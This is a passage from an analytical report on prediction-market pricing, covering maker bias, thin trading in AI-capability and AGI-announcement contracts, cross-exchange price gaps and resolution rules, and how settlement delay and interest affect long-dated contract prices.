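More trading has not removed the bias. Makers' win rate in single-name markets was close to the 'unrelated' rate in 2023 and most of 2024, but 10 to 18 percentage points above it by early 2026. Their net profit stayed between one and three cents a contract throughout.

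### What Polymarket's records add

A direct test of whether inventory affects makers' prices would compare two makers in the same market at the same time. If inventory matters, the maker who has sold more YES contracts should quote higher prices. If only information matters, and both have seen the same trades, their quotes should be the same. Kalshi does not publish which accounts made each trade, so researchers can't run this test with its public data.

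*The Favorite-Longshot Bias in Prediction Markets* (2026) uses a dataset built from Polymarket's ledger that gives the buyer's and seller's wallets for each trade and identifies the maker. *Beyond Profit Rankings* (2026) rebuilds wallets' positions from their trades and token transfers. According to the first paper, however, one person can use several wallets and several people can share one. A maker might also have an offsetting position on Kalshi, which Polymarket's ledger would not show. The ledger also does not record offers that nobody accepted or who posted them.

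Dubach (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Decentralized Prediction Market*, examined those offers using 52 days of Polymarket's public order-book feed, from 21 February to 15 April 2026. The sample was 600 markets, made up of the 100 with the most trading and 500 chosen at random from markets with at least 100 trades. Dubach matched the feed to the ledger for 28 of the days.

The median spread was about 18% of the price for contracts under 10 cents and 4% for those between 40 and 60 cents. Dubach suggests that makers charge more on cheap contracts because of the risk of holding them, but notes that testing this would require data on makers' inventories. A simpler explanation may be the one-cent minimum for whole-cent spreads, since a bid of 5 cents and an ask of 6 also give a spread of 18%. In cents, spreads were narrower on cheap contracts than on those near 50 cents, where 4% is 2 cents.

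Makers spread their orders fairly evenly across prices. In the median market, 13.6% of the contracts at the ten best price levels on each side were at the best bid and ask, compared with 10% under an equal spread. In 9% of markets, though, more than half were at the best bid and ask, so one large trade could remove most of the visible order book. Markets closer to settlement did not have thinner order books once Dubach allowed for their age, price and trading volume. The data came from a single date, so they don't show whether an individual market's order book thins as its deadline approaches.

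The median market had the equivalent of 32 equally active makers, a tenth of markets had about eight or fewer, and the most concentrated market had fewer than three. Qin and Yang report that the top 1% of maker addresses supplied 84.1% of makers' trading on Polymarket. This is compatible with the per-market figures because the top 1% is about 12,000 addresses across more than a million markets.

Inventory pressure falls when more makers share a position. In the earlier example, a lone dealer quoted 18.4 cents for a 12% chance, but eight such dealers would quote about 12.7 cents and 32 would quote about 12.2. Inventory pressure should therefore be small in Polymarket's typical market if its makers have similar risk tolerances and are separate people.

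Dubach also found that the feed shows which side of the order book changed, but not whether the taker was buying or selling. The directions Dubach inferred from the feed matched the ledger only about 59% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing and roughly 80% for a standard method used on share trades.

The errors are large enough to reverse results. Using the ledger instead of the feed changed the sign of λ in 15 of the 25 markets that Dubach could compare in one week, and in 13 of 30 in another. A study of Polymarket that infers trade direction from the feed could find that buying raises prices in a market where the ledger shows the opposite. Kalshi records the taker's side directly, so this problem does not affect Bartlett and O'Hara's results.

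Even with trade directions from the ledger, Dubach could not clearly separate information costs from other costs. Among 97 heavily traded markets, the median estimate of each was practically zero. Dubach compared prices only 60 seconds after each trade and sampled them once a minute, so the method could miss both slow and very fast effects.

### Contracts that name an AI company

Many AI contracts resemble the single-name markets in which takers overpaid most, but there is little evidence about AI contracts themselves. The only part of Bartlett and O'Hara's single-name group named after an AI laboratory is "OpenAI governance", which has 41 markets and about 1 million contracts, or 0.4% of the group's trading. Dubach's sample was mostly cryptocurrency (58%) and sport (24%).

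The closest match for a contract on an AGI announcement is one on whether a company will say a given word. In January 2026, Kalshi had a contract on whether Netflix would say "Warner Bros" during an earnings interview. When its co-chief executive said "Warner Brothers", the price rose to about 90 cents. Traders who had read the rules saw that this did not count and bought NO, and the price fell below 40 cents over the next 40 minutes. Makers lost $85,407 during the interview. A contract on a company "announcing AGI" could also depend on exact wording.

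The Wall Street Journal examined more than 35,000 Kalshi contracts of this kind, and Bartlett and O'Hara report its finding that YES bets at 50 cents paid out only about 40% of the time. They also measured the average overpricing of YES in other groups:

| Group of Kalshi markets | Average price minus payout rate, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Single-name | 4.5 |
| Entertainment | 3.1 |
| Other | 2.4 |
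| Sport | 1.3 |
| Politics | 1.1 |
| Weather | 1.0 |
| Broad-based | 0.2 |

If the Corvid AI release contract behaves like the average single-name market, a YES price of 45 cents means a chance of about 37%. The same price on an AI bill contract means about 44% if that contract behaves like the average political market. Only the downward direction of the first correction is reasonably safe. Single-name markets were overpriced at every price level, but too few of them were AI contracts to measure the size of the correction for AI separately.

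The wording of the question matters too. It isn't clear whether takers prefer the word YES or prefer to bet that something will happen. If a contract pays YES when Corvid AI misses its deadline, a preference for the word YES would make the chance of a delay look too high, while a preference for betting that something will happen would make it look too low.

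## Thin trading in contracts on AI capabilities

Trading in AI contracts varies widely between questions. Polymarket has a contract that resolves YES if any model scores at least 1,560 for coding on Arena by the end of 2026. Struct's *Will any AI model reach 1560 Coding Arena Score* lists 29 traders and $1,151 in trading for it. Polymarket's ten contracts on which company would have the best model at the end of June 2026 had already drawn $1.9 million in trading by mid-March, according to Polyguana's *Which company has best AI model end of June?*.

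The table compares these with three other AI questions. The figures on AGI announcements come from Struct, which tracks Polymarket's trades, and from ClearMarket's *Will OpenAI announce it has achieved AGI before 2027?*. The figure for Anthropic comes from Polymarket's *What will Anthropic's IPO valuation be?*.

| Polymarket question | Date of figure | Trading so far |
|---|---|---|
| Which company has the best model at the end of June 2026? | Mid-March 2026 | $1.9 million |
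| Will OpenAI announce AGI by the end of 2025? | After the deadline | $358,000 |
| What will Anthropic be worth when it goes public? | 4 November 2026 | $319,000 |
| Will OpenAI announce AGI before 2027? | Early June 2026 | $78,000 |
| Will any model score 1,560 for coding in 2026? | 2026 | $1,151 |

The least-traded question is also the only one about a fixed level of ability.

### Probabilities without trades

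In late April 2026, Orrery's *Will any AI model reach 1600 Coding Arena Score* showed a 50% chance for a harder version of the coding question. Nobody had traded the contract in the previous 24 hours, and the standing offers totaled $209. The bid and ask were 53.7 cents apart, so if 50% was the midpoint, a buyer would have paid about 77 cents and a seller would have received about 23. The displayed probability still fell by 0.1 percentage points that day and rose by 3 over the week.

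A bid at 23 cents and an ask at 77 are consistent with almost any reasonable belief about the question. Their midpoint, 50%, is roughly what a display would show if nobody had an opinion.

Displayed percentages can also add up to about 100% when quotes are wide. Polymarket divided Anthropic's possible value at its stock-market launch into ranges, and on 4 November 2026 the percentages it displayed for the seven ranges with a dollar value added up to about 99%. But buying YES on all seven would have cost $1.115, although at most one could pay $1. For the range from $2 trillion to $2.25 trillion, YES cost 11.1 cents and NO cost 96.8 cents, so a seller of YES could get only 3.2 cents. Polymarket displayed 7%, the midpoint between 3.2 and 11.1 cents.

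Risk.net's analysis *Liquidity on Kalshi, Polymarket ‘too thin’ for institutional use* found patchy trading and a high price impact even in the two exchanges' financial and economic contracts, which cover subjects such as inflation that attract far more traders than AI capabilities.

### One AGI question with two prices

In mid-June 2026, a contract on whether OpenAI would announce AGI before 2027 stood at about 5% on Kalshi and 13% on Polymarket. A trader could apparently buy YES on Kalshi for 5 cents and NO on Polymarket for 87 cents. The pair would cost 92 cents and pay $1 whether or not OpenAI made the announcement, a return of 8.7% in six and a half months, or about 16% a year.

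Most of that return disappears once the trader has to buy at the prices sellers are asking. On 8 June, Kalshi's contracts on whether any company would announce AGI had bid-ask spreads of 4 cents. If each OpenAI price were the midpoint of a 4-cent spread, YES on Kalshi would cost 7 cents and NO on Polymarket would cost 89 cents, for a total of 96 cents.

Kalshi's standard taker fee is 7% of p × (1 − p) per contract, where p is the price, or about half a cent here. Polymarket charged no fees on its 2025 AGI contract. The profit is then about 3.5 cents for each pair of contracts, one on each exchange, so a trader who bought 1,000 pairs would tie up $965 until the end of the year to make $35. That is about 7% a year, before allowing for the risk that the exchanges settle the question differently. A thin order book may not contain 1,000 contracts at those prices, and some Americans may be unable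 to buy both halves because Polymarket directs US customers to a separate exchange.

The two exchanges also ask slightly different questions. In *When will OpenAI achieve AGI?*, Solflare, a cryptocurrency wallet that offers Kalshi's contracts, gives Kalshi's rule for the version that ends in 2029. Struct gives Polymarket's rule for the version that ended in 2025.

| | Kalshi | Polymarket |
|---|---|---|
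| What has to happen | OpenAI announces that it has attained AGI | OpenAI or an official representative announces that it has created an AGI |
| What counts as evidence | OpenAI | Official information from OpenAI or its representative, and also a consensus of credible reporting |

Neither rule defines AGI, and an independent finding that OpenAI had built it would not count.

Polymarket settles the question through an "optimistic oracle" run by a project called UMA. An approved account proposes an answer, which stands unless someone disputes it. If the dispute continues, holders of UMA's tokens vote on it. ClearMarket labels the 2026 contract "multiple sources, no tie-break" because the rules don't set which source takes priority if they conflict.

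Suppose an OpenAI executive tells a podcast that the company has "basically" built AGI, and newspapers report this as an announcement. UMA's voters might accept the newspapers' reading while Kalshi waits for a formal statement from the company. The trader who holds YES on Kalshi and NO on Polymarket would then lose both halves. The pair has four possible results:

| Kalshi settles | Polymarket settles | The pair pays |
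|---|---|---|
| YES | YES | $1 |
| NO | NO | $1 |
| YES | NO | $2 |
| NO | YES | Nothing |

The expected payment is therefore $1, plus the chance of the third result, minus the chance of the fourth. Polymarket accepts more kinds of evidence, so the fourth result is more likely than the third. If the third has a negligible chance and the fourth has a 3.5% chance, the trader's expected profit after costs is zero.

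If both prices were exactly right, there would be a 5% chance of an announcement that satisfied Kalshi and an 8% chance of one that satisfied only Polymarket. Ambiguous announcements are plausible for a term with no agreed meaning, but it is hard to believe that they account for three-fifths of the chance that Polymarket pays YES. Part of the gap between the two prices probably remains because trading costs would exceed the profit from closing it.

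Kalshi's own price also fell, from 15% in spring 2026, as shown on Solflare, to 5%. If OpenAI were equally likely to make the announcement on any day, the shorter time left before the deadline would have lowered the price only to about 11% or 12% by mid-June without any news. Polymarket's price was 12% in early June. Either Kalshi's traders had learned something that Polymarket's ignored, or a few orders pushed the Kalshi price down.

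### A later deadline at a lower price

On 8 June, Kalshi's headline price was 72 cents for any company announcing AGI before 2030 and 69 cents for an announcement before 2031. The two prices can't both be read as probabilities, because every announcement before 2030 is also an announcement before 2031, which makes the second event at least as likely as the first.

The offers in the order books were not contradictory:

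| Contract | Bid | Ask | Midpoint | Headline price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any company announces AGI before 2030 | 68 | 72 | 70 | 72 |
| Any company announces AGI before 2031 | 69 | 73 | 71 | 69 |

The headline price for 2030 equals the ask and the one for 2031 equals the bid, as would happen if the latest trade was a purchase in the 2030 contract and a sale in the 2031 contract. The midpoints between bid and ask are in the correct order, with 2031 above 2030, and imply a 1% chance of a first announcement in 2030.

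At the headline prices, buying YES on the later deadline and NO on the earlier one would cost 69 + 28, or 97 cents. The pair pays $1 if a company announces AGI before 2030, $1 if none does before 2031, and $2 if the first announcement comes in 2030. But the real offers are 73 cents for YES and 32 for NO, or $1.05 in total. At that price the trader loses 5 cents unless the first announcement comes in 2030, so the trade makes money on average only if the chance of that is above 5%.

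When two contracts have deadlines a year apart, the difference between their prices is small, and spreads of 4 cents are too wide to measure it. The quotes are compatible with any chance from zero to 5% that the milestone is reached between the deadlines.

Price differences between more distant deadlines can be more informative. The spring prices for OpenAI alone were 15% before 2027, 26% before 2028 and 44% before 2030. These imply an 85% chance that OpenAI will not announce AGI before 2027 and, if it doesn't, a chance of 11/85, or 13%, that it will do so in 2027. The same calculation for 2028 and 2029 together gives 18/74, or 24%, which is also about 13% a year. If the prices were precise enough to interpret this way, they implied that an announcement was about equally likely in each of those three years, provided it had not already happened. Traders who expected a particular model or business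 event to trigger the announcement would have produced a less even pattern.

### How the 2025 contract ended

OpenAI did not announce AGI in 2025, so Polymarket's contract on whether it would do so by 31 December paid out to holders of NO. Struct counts about 1,000 traders and 5,290 transactions over the contract's life. The average transaction was about $68.

The last 25 trades listed were all at 0.1 cents for YES or 99.9 cents for NO. These trades were too small to support reading 0.1 cents as a precise probability of one in a thousand. Nineteen of them were purchases of YES, which totaled 61 cents, and the largest was for 9 cents. A trader who thought the true chance was one in ten thousand could not have made a worthwhile profit by betting against these buyers.

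The sales were larger. One trader sold about 2,250 NO contracts at 99.9 cents, giving up $2.25 to receive roughly $2,248 before settlement. The matching orders came from people selling YES rather than buying NO. In such trades, Polymarket converts each pair of YES and NO contracts back into $1 and divides it between the two sellers. The 0.1-cent YES price was what NO holders paid per contract to get their money back slightly sooner.

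### The monthly best-model contracts

Trading is much heavier in the monthly contracts on the best AI model. In mid-March 2026, Polymarket's ten contracts for the end of June had $144,500 of trading in the previous 24 hours, according to Polyguana, and about $241,000 of standing offers.

Their prices also fitted together. Polyguana listed the price of NO next to each company's name, including 54 cents for Anthropic, 71 for Google and 97 for DeepSeek. A hurried reader could easily take the last figure for a 97% chance that DeepSeek would win. Subtracting each price from $1 gives the chances of winning:

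| Company | Price of NO | Implied chance of winning |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 54 cents | 46% |
| Google | 71 cents | 29% |
| OpenAI | 89 cents | 11% |
| xAI | 94 cents | 6% |
| DeepSeek | 97 cents | 3% |
| Alibaba | 99 cents | 1% |
| Z.ai | 99 cents | 1% |
| Moonshot, Mistral and Meituan | 100 cents each | 0% each |

The chances add up to 97%, which leaves 3% for rounding and for companies not on the list. Traders could have profited if the total had been far from 100%, and the market was large enough to make checking worthwhile.

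*AI模型競賽白熱化 谷歌十月稱霸預測市場* (吳, 2026) reported that on 13 October 2026 Polymarket gave Google a 70% chance of winning that month, Anthropic 23%, Meta 3.5% and OpenAI less than 1%. Meta's price had been about 1.5% until it released its Muse Wonder models. Google won, though a single result can't show whether 70% was right.

Every model that Kalshi had listed for October lost, so someone who had tried to profit from a price gap by buying YES on all of Google's listed models on Kalshi and NO on Google on Polymarket would have lost both bets. This is the fourth result in the AGI table, and it happened here even though a published leaderboard clearly showed who finished first.

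### The coding leaderboard and the panel

Kalshi also has contracts on which company will have the best coding model at the end of 2026. They settle according to the "Coding Average" on LiveBench, a site that tests models on writing new code and completing existing code. LiveBench rewrites its questions regularly so that models can't memorise the answers. Kalshi will check the ranking at 10 a.m. Eastern time on 31 December and will ignore later revisions. LiveBench's staff are not allowed to trade the contracts.

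A 10 June copy of Solflare's *Which AI company will have the best coding model* shows Anthropic at 62%, OpenAI at 31% and Google at 6%. Anthropic's price was still close to 60 cents by late August, according to *AI編碼模型王座爭奪戰 Kalshi與專家對冠軍看法分歧* (2026) from the Taiwanese news outlet 商傳媒. In between, Anthropic withdrew its leading model, Claude Fable 5, because of US export controls and brought it back on 1 July with new safety filters.

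Claude Fable 5 then led the ranking with 85.99 points. OpenAI held four of the top six places, with its best model at 83.94. Google's best model was 16th, at 78.89.

商傳媒 also reported that an eight-member panel disagreed with the market. The panel's median forecasts were 35.0% for Anthropic, 36.7% for OpenAI and 9.5% for a company that Kalshi does not list. Seven of the eight members thought the most important question was whether OpenAI would release a version of GPT-5.6 under Codex, its brand for coding models. A market price near 60% would make sense if traders thought a two-point lead was likely to last. The panel evidently expected four more months of releases to matter more than that lead.

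It is unclear whether the panel consisted of people or AI models. The article describes its "AI jury" as a group of experts from different fields but names none of them. The median forecast of 36.7% is slight evidence that they were AI models. The median of eight forecasts is halfway between the fourth and fifth highest, so forecasts in whole percentages would give a median ending in .0 or .5. A median of 36.7% requires either a forecast with a decimal place or some later adjustment, which would be more natural for software than for people. If the panel did consist of AI models, some may have come from the companies in the contest, and eight models trained on similar text would not give eight independent opinions.

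In either case, the panel's forecast affects the price only if somebody bets on it. In Wolfers and Zitzewitz's model of traders with logarithmic utility, a person with $1,000 who believes the chance is 35% would spend about $417 on NO contracts on Anthropic at 40 cents each. If eight such people joined traders who had $20,000 between them and believed the chance was 60%, the price of a YES contract would fall from 60 cents to about 53 cents. Nothing suggests that the panel's members bet, so its forecast is best read as a separate, much lower estimate.

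### When an unlisted company wins

Kalshi lists nine companies on the coding question. If another company comes first, all nine YES contracts pay nothing, so their prices should add up to $1 minus the chance of an unlisted winner. On 10 June, the prices for Anthropic, OpenAI and Google alone added up to 99 cents, which left one cent for the six other listed companies and all unlisted ones.

That seems too little. In August, the fifth-ranked model on LiveBench belonged to Abacus.AI, which has no Kalshi contract. Abacus.AI built it by further training Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, which raised the score from 81.45 to 82.47. Any company that can download a strong open model could do something similar, and a better open model could appear before the end of the year.

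A trader who believed the panel's 9.5% could bet on it by buying NO on all three leading companies:

1. At the June prices, the three contracts cost 38 + 69 + 94 = 201 cents.
2. If one of the three companies wins, two of the contracts pay, for $2.
3. If any other company wins, all three pay, for $3.
4. With a 9.5% chance of an unlisted winner, the expected payment is at least $2.095, for a profit of 8.5 cents.

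Kalshi's taker fees on the three purchases come to about 3.5 cents, leaving a profit of 5 cents on just over $2 tied up for more than six months. If each NO cost two cents more than the displayed price implies, the trade would lose money. The three prices could therefore stay too high by several cents in total without anyone having a worthwhile trade, and a reader estimating each company's chance of winning should lower them somewhat to allow for a win by some other company.

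Similar-looking contracts on Polymarket don't solve the problem, because they resolve under different rules. Struct's *Will OpenAI have the best AI model for coding on March 31* describes a Polymarket contract that also used LiveBench's coding average, but with the same noon check and alphabetical tie-break as Polymarket's Arena contracts. The tie-break would have favored Anthropic in any tie with Google or OpenAI. If LiveBench had been offline at noon, Polymarket would have used the first ranking available afterwards.

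Prediction Hunt's *Which AI company will have the best coding model* pairs the Kalshi contract with a less similar Polymarket contract, which pays on the first company to reach 1,550 on Arena's general text leaderboard at any time in 2026. Prediction Hunt reports a spread of 22.5% between the platforms and an average of 37.8% for Anthropic. But Anthropic could reach 1,550 first in July and still be second on LiveBench in December. The spread is therefore the difference between the prices of two separate events, and the average is not the probability of either.

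### How long a random trade moves a price

Price gaps between exchanges and contradictory prices across deadlines show that prices in thin markets can be wrong, but not how long the errors last. Rasooly and Rozzi measured this in an experiment with random trades on Manifold, where people bet with play money that they could, at the time, turn into donations to charity.

Manifold prices these trades with a formula based on a reserve of YES and NO contracts, not with an order book. If the reserve contains y YES contracts and n NO contracts, the price of YES is n/(n + y), and in the simplest version a purchase has to leave the product of y and n unchanged. With 1,000 of each, the price is 50%. Someone who spends about 106 units of play money gets 201 YES contracts, which leaves about 905 YES and 1,106 NO in the reserve and raises the price to 55%.

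Rasooly and Rozzi randomly assigned each of the 817 markets to one of three groups. They bought YES in the first group until the price rose 5 percentage points, bought NO in the second until it fell 5 points, and did nothing in the third. They excluded any market that would have cost more than 200 units (worth $2 in donations) to move. Their trades contained no information about the events, so prices based only on the evidence should have returned to their earlier levels.

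The table shows how far apart the average prices of the YES and NO groups were afterwards, allowing for their starting prices.

| Time after the trades | Gap between the groups |
|---|---|
| Immediately | 10 points |
| 1 week | 7.5 points |
| 30 days | 6.9 points |
| 60 days | 5.6 points |

Other traders undid a quarter of the change in the first week but only another 6% of it in the next three weeks. After 60 days, excluding the 46 markets that had already settled, the remaining gap was 5.9 points, plus or minus about 2 points.

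After a week, traders had undone 47% of the price change in markets whose question also appeared on Metaculus and 23% in other markets. They had undone 33% in markets with at least the median number of traders and 17% in those with fewer. The clearest difference was between markets with recent trading, at 51%, and inactive ones, at 19%. The other two differences could more easily be due to chance.

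According to Rasooly and Rozzi, price changes persist partly because traders learn from the price. Traders who see a price of 55% may conclude that others know something and raise their own estimates, which keeps the price up. In their simulations, 11 traders with fixed opinions reversed about 40% of the price change caused by a random purchase, and 61 such traders reversed 82%. Traders who always adopted the market price as their own belief reversed none of it.

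Earlier research had found much faster corrections. Wolfers and Zitzewitz concluded in 2004 that attempts to manipulate prices had little visible effect after a short transition. In a 1998 experiment with horse races, Colin Camerer placed large bets and then cancelled them, and their effect on the odds disappeared within about 20 minutes. But bettors see thousands of horse races and probably agree roughly on a horse's chances, whereas far fewer people have a settled view of when a company will announce AGI.

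The Manifold results are unusually relevant to AI contracts. Artificial intelligence was the most common subject, with 103 of the 817 markets, although Rasooly and Rozzi do not report results for those markets separately. The average market had 27 traders at the time of the bet, close to the 29 in Polymarket's contract on a coding score of 1,560. Rasooly and Rozzi excluded markets with fewer than ten traders and those that would settle after 2025. Errors might last even longer in the excluded markets.

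One objection to the main experiment is that it used play money. The researchers repeated it in 110 Manifold markets that used a currency convertible to dollars, moving each price up or down by 4 points. The gap between the two groups shrank from 8 points to 4.6 in six days. Prices recovered faster than in the main experiment, but the sample was small, and the true gap after six days could have been anywhere from about 2 points to 7.5. Each trade cost an average of $15.72.

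Both experiments used Manifold's pricing formula, so neither shows how quickly an order book recovers. On Kalshi or Polymarket, a market maker who thinks a purchase was uninformed can immediately post a new offer at the old price, while one who suspects an insider will leave the price where it is. Price moves may also last in large markets, because Rasooly and Rozzi's model predicts that a move of a given size lasts longer when it costs more to reverse.

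If price moves caused by uninformed orders fade as slowly in the AGI contracts as they did on Manifold, the 8-point gap between Kalshi and Polymarket would be unsurprising. If one such order had opened the gap, about 6 points would remain after a week and about 4.5 after two months.

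## Contracts that pay years later

The trade that would have closed the gap between Kalshi's and Polymarket's AGI prices in June 2026 returned about 7% a year, so traders who could earn more elsewhere had reason not to make it. When a contract settles years from now, the cost of waiting for the payout can keep its price far from the probability, even if every trader knows that probability.

### A wrong price that nobody corrects

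Suppose every well-informed trader thinks an event has a 3% chance of happening within a year, and wants 8% a year on money they tie up. A NO contract will pay 97 cents on average when it settles, so these traders will pay at most 97/1.08, or 89.8 cents, for it now. Buying NO at 89.8 cents is the same trade as selling YES at 10.2 cents, so none of them will sell YES for less than that. YES will pay 3 cents on average, so none of them will pay more than 2.8 cents for it.

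If informed traders are the only people posting offers, the bid is 2.8 cents, the ask is 10.2 and the midpoint is 6.5, more than twice the 3% chance they all believe in. If a few enthusiasts trade YES among themselves at 9 or 10 cents, the informed traders have no reason to step in. They start selling at 10.2 cents, but to sell 1,000 contracts they must put up $898 against the enthusiasts' $102, for an expected profit of $72 a year later.

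More generally, if traders all put the probability at q and need each dollar to grow to R dollars by settlement, they have no reason to trade at any price between q/R and 1 − (1 − q)/R. The table gives these limits, in cents, for traders who want 8% a year.

| Shared belief | Limits, one year out | Midpoint | Limits, four years out | Midpoint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 2.8 to 10.2 | 6.5 | 2.2 to 28.7 | 15.5 |
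| 20% | 18.5 to 25.9 | 22.2 | 14.7 to 41.2 | 28.0 |
| 50% | 46.3 to 53.7 | 50.0 | 36.8 to 63.2 | 50.0 |
| 97% | 89.8 to 97.2 | 93.5 | 71.3 to 97.8 | 84.5 |

The midpoint is always closer to 50 cents than the belief is, 7% closer when settlement is a year away and 26.5% closer when it is four years away.

### Why full collateral pushes prices towards 50%

With full collateral, the cheaper side of a contract ties up less money. Someone who thinks a 20-cent contract is worth 22 cents puts up 20 cents and expects to earn 10%. Someone who thinks it is worth 18 cents has to put up 80 cents for NO and expects to earn 2.5%. If both want at least 8%, only the first trades, and the price rises. Above 50 cents, NO is the cheaper side, so the same effect pushes the price down.

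Antweiler built this asymmetry into a model of long-term prediction markets in 2012. Maresca (2026), in *Can Interest-Bearing Positions Solve the Long-Horizon Problem in Prediction Markets?*, sets it out and extends it. If money elsewhere earns r a year and the contract settles in T years, the model subtracts

ψ = 1 − e^(−rT)

from the winnings on every bet. A trader with belief q then buys YES at price p in proportion to

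ln(q/(1 − q)) − ln(p/(1 − p − ψ)),

and buys NO in proportion to

ln((p − ψ)/(1 − p)) − ln(q/(1 − q)).

When both amounts are negative, the trader stays out. This happens between the same limits as in the table, because ψ equals 1 − 1/R. The market price is where purchases of YES and NO balance. In Maresca's version, traders can also invest in a risky asset that resembles the stock market. For an event two years away with a true chance of 5%, traders' average estimate is 5.4% and the price is 11.5 cents. When the event is four days away, the error is about 0.03 points.

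*Do Prediction Markets Produce Well-Calibrated Probability Forecasts?* (Page and Clemen, 2013) reaches the same conclusion by assuming that people value later payments less. In their model, traders whose beliefs are close to the price drop out, and more of them drop out on the expensive side. Page and Clemen examined more than 500,000 transactions in 1,787 markets on Intrade, a now-closed exchange. Prices were reasonably well calibrated near the end of a contract's life and too close to 50 cents far from it. Maresca puts the error at between 4.7 and 10.9 percentage points for prices of 20 and 80 cents in markets with over 100 days to run.

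### Measuring the discount on Polymarket

These field estimates can't separate the cost of waiting from other differences between near and distant contracts, such as how much anyone knows about the event. Gebele and Matthes (2026), in *When Certainty Is Not Worth It*, try to isolate it by looking at contracts whose outcome is hardly in doubt. Their pricing equation is

P = E[X] · D(τ).

E[X] is the probability that the contract pays, τ is the time until the holder can collect the dollar, and D(τ) is the settlement discount, a number between 0 and 1. If a contract is 95% likely to pay and its settlement discount is 0.96, it costs 91.2 cents.

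The equation can't hold for both YES and NO in the same market. If both were discounted, the pair would cost less than $1, and anyone could buy it and immediately exchange it for $1. For an unlikely event, the discount falls mostly on NO, and YES costs $1 minus the price of NO.

Gebele and Matthes illustrate this with a Polymarket contract on whether Jesus Christ would return in 2025. For months NO cost about 96 cents and YES about 4. A trader who spent $1,000 on NO would have made about 4.2% by tying up the money for most of a year. Someone certain that NO would win could reasonably have kept the money in a savings account instead, so the 4-cent price of YES need not measure anyone's belief in the Second Coming.

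They recovered the discount from many such contracts in four steps:

1. Take Polymarket questions open for at least two weeks in which YES or NO stayed at 90 cents or more for seven days running, and drop those that later reversed sharply.
2. Sort the prices by time to settlement and find the highest ones at each distance. These should belong to the contracts with the least remaining doubt.
3. Convert the gap between those prices and $1 into an annual rate. A price of 98 cents six months from settlement gives 4.1%.
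4. Divide other prices by the resulting discount, and check whether they fit the results better.

Before the correction, contracts at 90 cents or more were underpriced by an extra 6.1 percentage points for each additional year to settlement. Gebele and Matthes call this slope the horizon gradient. The size of the reduction depends on how strictly "the highest prices" are defined:

| Prices used to estimate the discount | Average annual rate | Horizon gradient, in points per year | Reduction |
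|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | | 6.1 | |
| The highest | 3.06% | 3.2 | 48% |
| Top 0.1% | 4.36% | 2.4 | 60% |
| Top 0.5% | 6.89% | 0.8 | 88% |

The reductions were slightly larger, at 56% to 93%, when they estimated the discount on one set of events and applied it to another.

The upper figures probably overstate the discount for waiting. Any real doubt reflected in the chosen prices is counted as part of the discount, and the top 0.5% of prices reflect more doubt than the very highest. Dropping the contracts that later reversed also removes cases in which an apparent certainty failed, so the remaining favourites look more underpriced than they were to a trader at the time. This effect is probably largest for distant contracts, which have longer to reverse.

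The discount also explains less about prices that are not close to certainty. In a wider sample that includes such prices, correcting for the discount removed 20% of the calibration error for contracts more than 180 days from settlement and about 1% for those in their final month.

### Getting the dollar back early

Two features of an exchange can shrink the discount. One lets traders take out part of their money before settlement. Suppose exactly one of three companies, A, B and C, will win a contest. A trader who holds NO on A and NO on B will receive $1 if A or B wins and $2 if C wins. That is the same as holding $1 in cash plus a YES on C. On some questions with several outcomes, Polymarket lets the trader make this conversion immediately, so only the money in the YES on C stays tied up until settlement.

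If the trader holds m NO contracts that are nearly certain to pay, the conversion spreads one contract's discount over all m. With eight candidates and a 4% discount, seven NO contracts should cost an average of 99.4 cents each, compared with 96 cents for a standalone NO contract. Gebele and Matthes found that prices in convertible markets were closer to $1 across most horizons, and closer still when there were more outcomes. A question such as whether any company will announce AGI before 2030 has no rival outcomes, so traders can't convert its NO contracts this way.

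Kalshi's *Collateral Return* describes a similar option, which gives traders cash back early on hedged positions in mutually exclusive and "directional" groups of markets. These groups may include a series of deadlines for the same event. The option is off by default for new users, and turning it on can stop traders from selling some of their positions.

The other feature is interest, which Kalshi pays on open positions as well as cash. The rate was 4.05% when this began on 10 October 2024 (Kalshi, *Great deal. Bad graphic design*). In early December 2026 it was 3.50% for US users with an average monthly balance of at least $250. Kalshi calculates the interest daily from the last traded prices and can change the rate at any time.

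Polymarket pays 4.00%, but only on selected questions. In March 2026, its *What are we doing?* listed 13 eligible events, all about elections, national leaders or the war in Ukraine, and none about AI.

In the one-year example, a trader who wants 8% and receives 3.5% in interest needs 4.5% from the contract, so the lowest price at which that trader will sell YES falls from 10.2 cents to 7.2 cents. A trader who wants only 3.5% will sell at any price above 3 cents.

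Gebele and Matthes found that near-certain contracts traded closer to $1 on Kalshi than on Polymarket, and that prices there varied less with time to settlement. This fits the interest explanation, though the exchanges also differ in their users, fees and subjects. Quantcha's *How the Seahawks Exposed Polymarket’s Long-Term Problem*, a post from a software vendor, compares prices on the Seattle Seahawks winning the next Super Bowl. With about nine months to go, the price was 10.5% on Polymarket and 8.5% on Kalshi. If Kalshi's price matched the true probability, buying NO on Polymarket would have earned about 3% a year on average, less than US government debt paid.

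Lock-up could also explain up to half of the 8-point gap between the exchanges' OpenAI prices in June. If the chance was 5%, a trader who wanted an 8% annual return would not have sold YES on Polymarket for less than 8.9 cents.

Polymarket pays rewards on only some contracts, which might make its other prices less accurate. It pays them on both YES and NO, so a trader can hold equal numbers of each and earn 4% without betting on the outcome. Gebele and Matthes suggest that traders with this option may demand a higher return from contracts that pay no reward, but they have not yet seen clear evidence of this in the data.

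### A simulated market

Maresca wanted to know how much paying interest improves prices. Few long-term contracts had settled since Kalshi and Polymarket began paying it, so Maresca simulated the market with traders run by OpenAI's GPT-5.2.

Each of the 400 simulated markets had ten traders with $10,000 each. Five were told to tolerate high risk and five medium risk. The event had a true chance of either 5% or 95%. The traders did not know this chance, but each saw the results of 200 random draws made with it. They traded for ten rounds and then invested their remaining cash in a safe asset or a risky one. In half the markets, the event was four days away and other investments earned almost nothing. In the other half, it was two years away, the safe asset paid 8% over the period and the risky one paid 20% on average. Half the markets in each group paid interest on contracts at the safe rate.

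| | Four days, no interest | Two years, no interest | Two years, with interest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average error of the final price | 2.0 points | 2.8 points | 2.1 points |
| Share of wealth in contracts | 74.9% | 16.9% | 61.6% |
| Final bid-ask spread | 1.3 cents | 2.7 cents | 2.3 cents |

The longer wait added 0.72 percentage points to the error, and interest removed 0.60 of those points (about 83%). The effect on participation was much larger. When Maresca measured the error from the midpoint instead of the last trade, the longer wait added only 0.4 points, which was not statistically significant.

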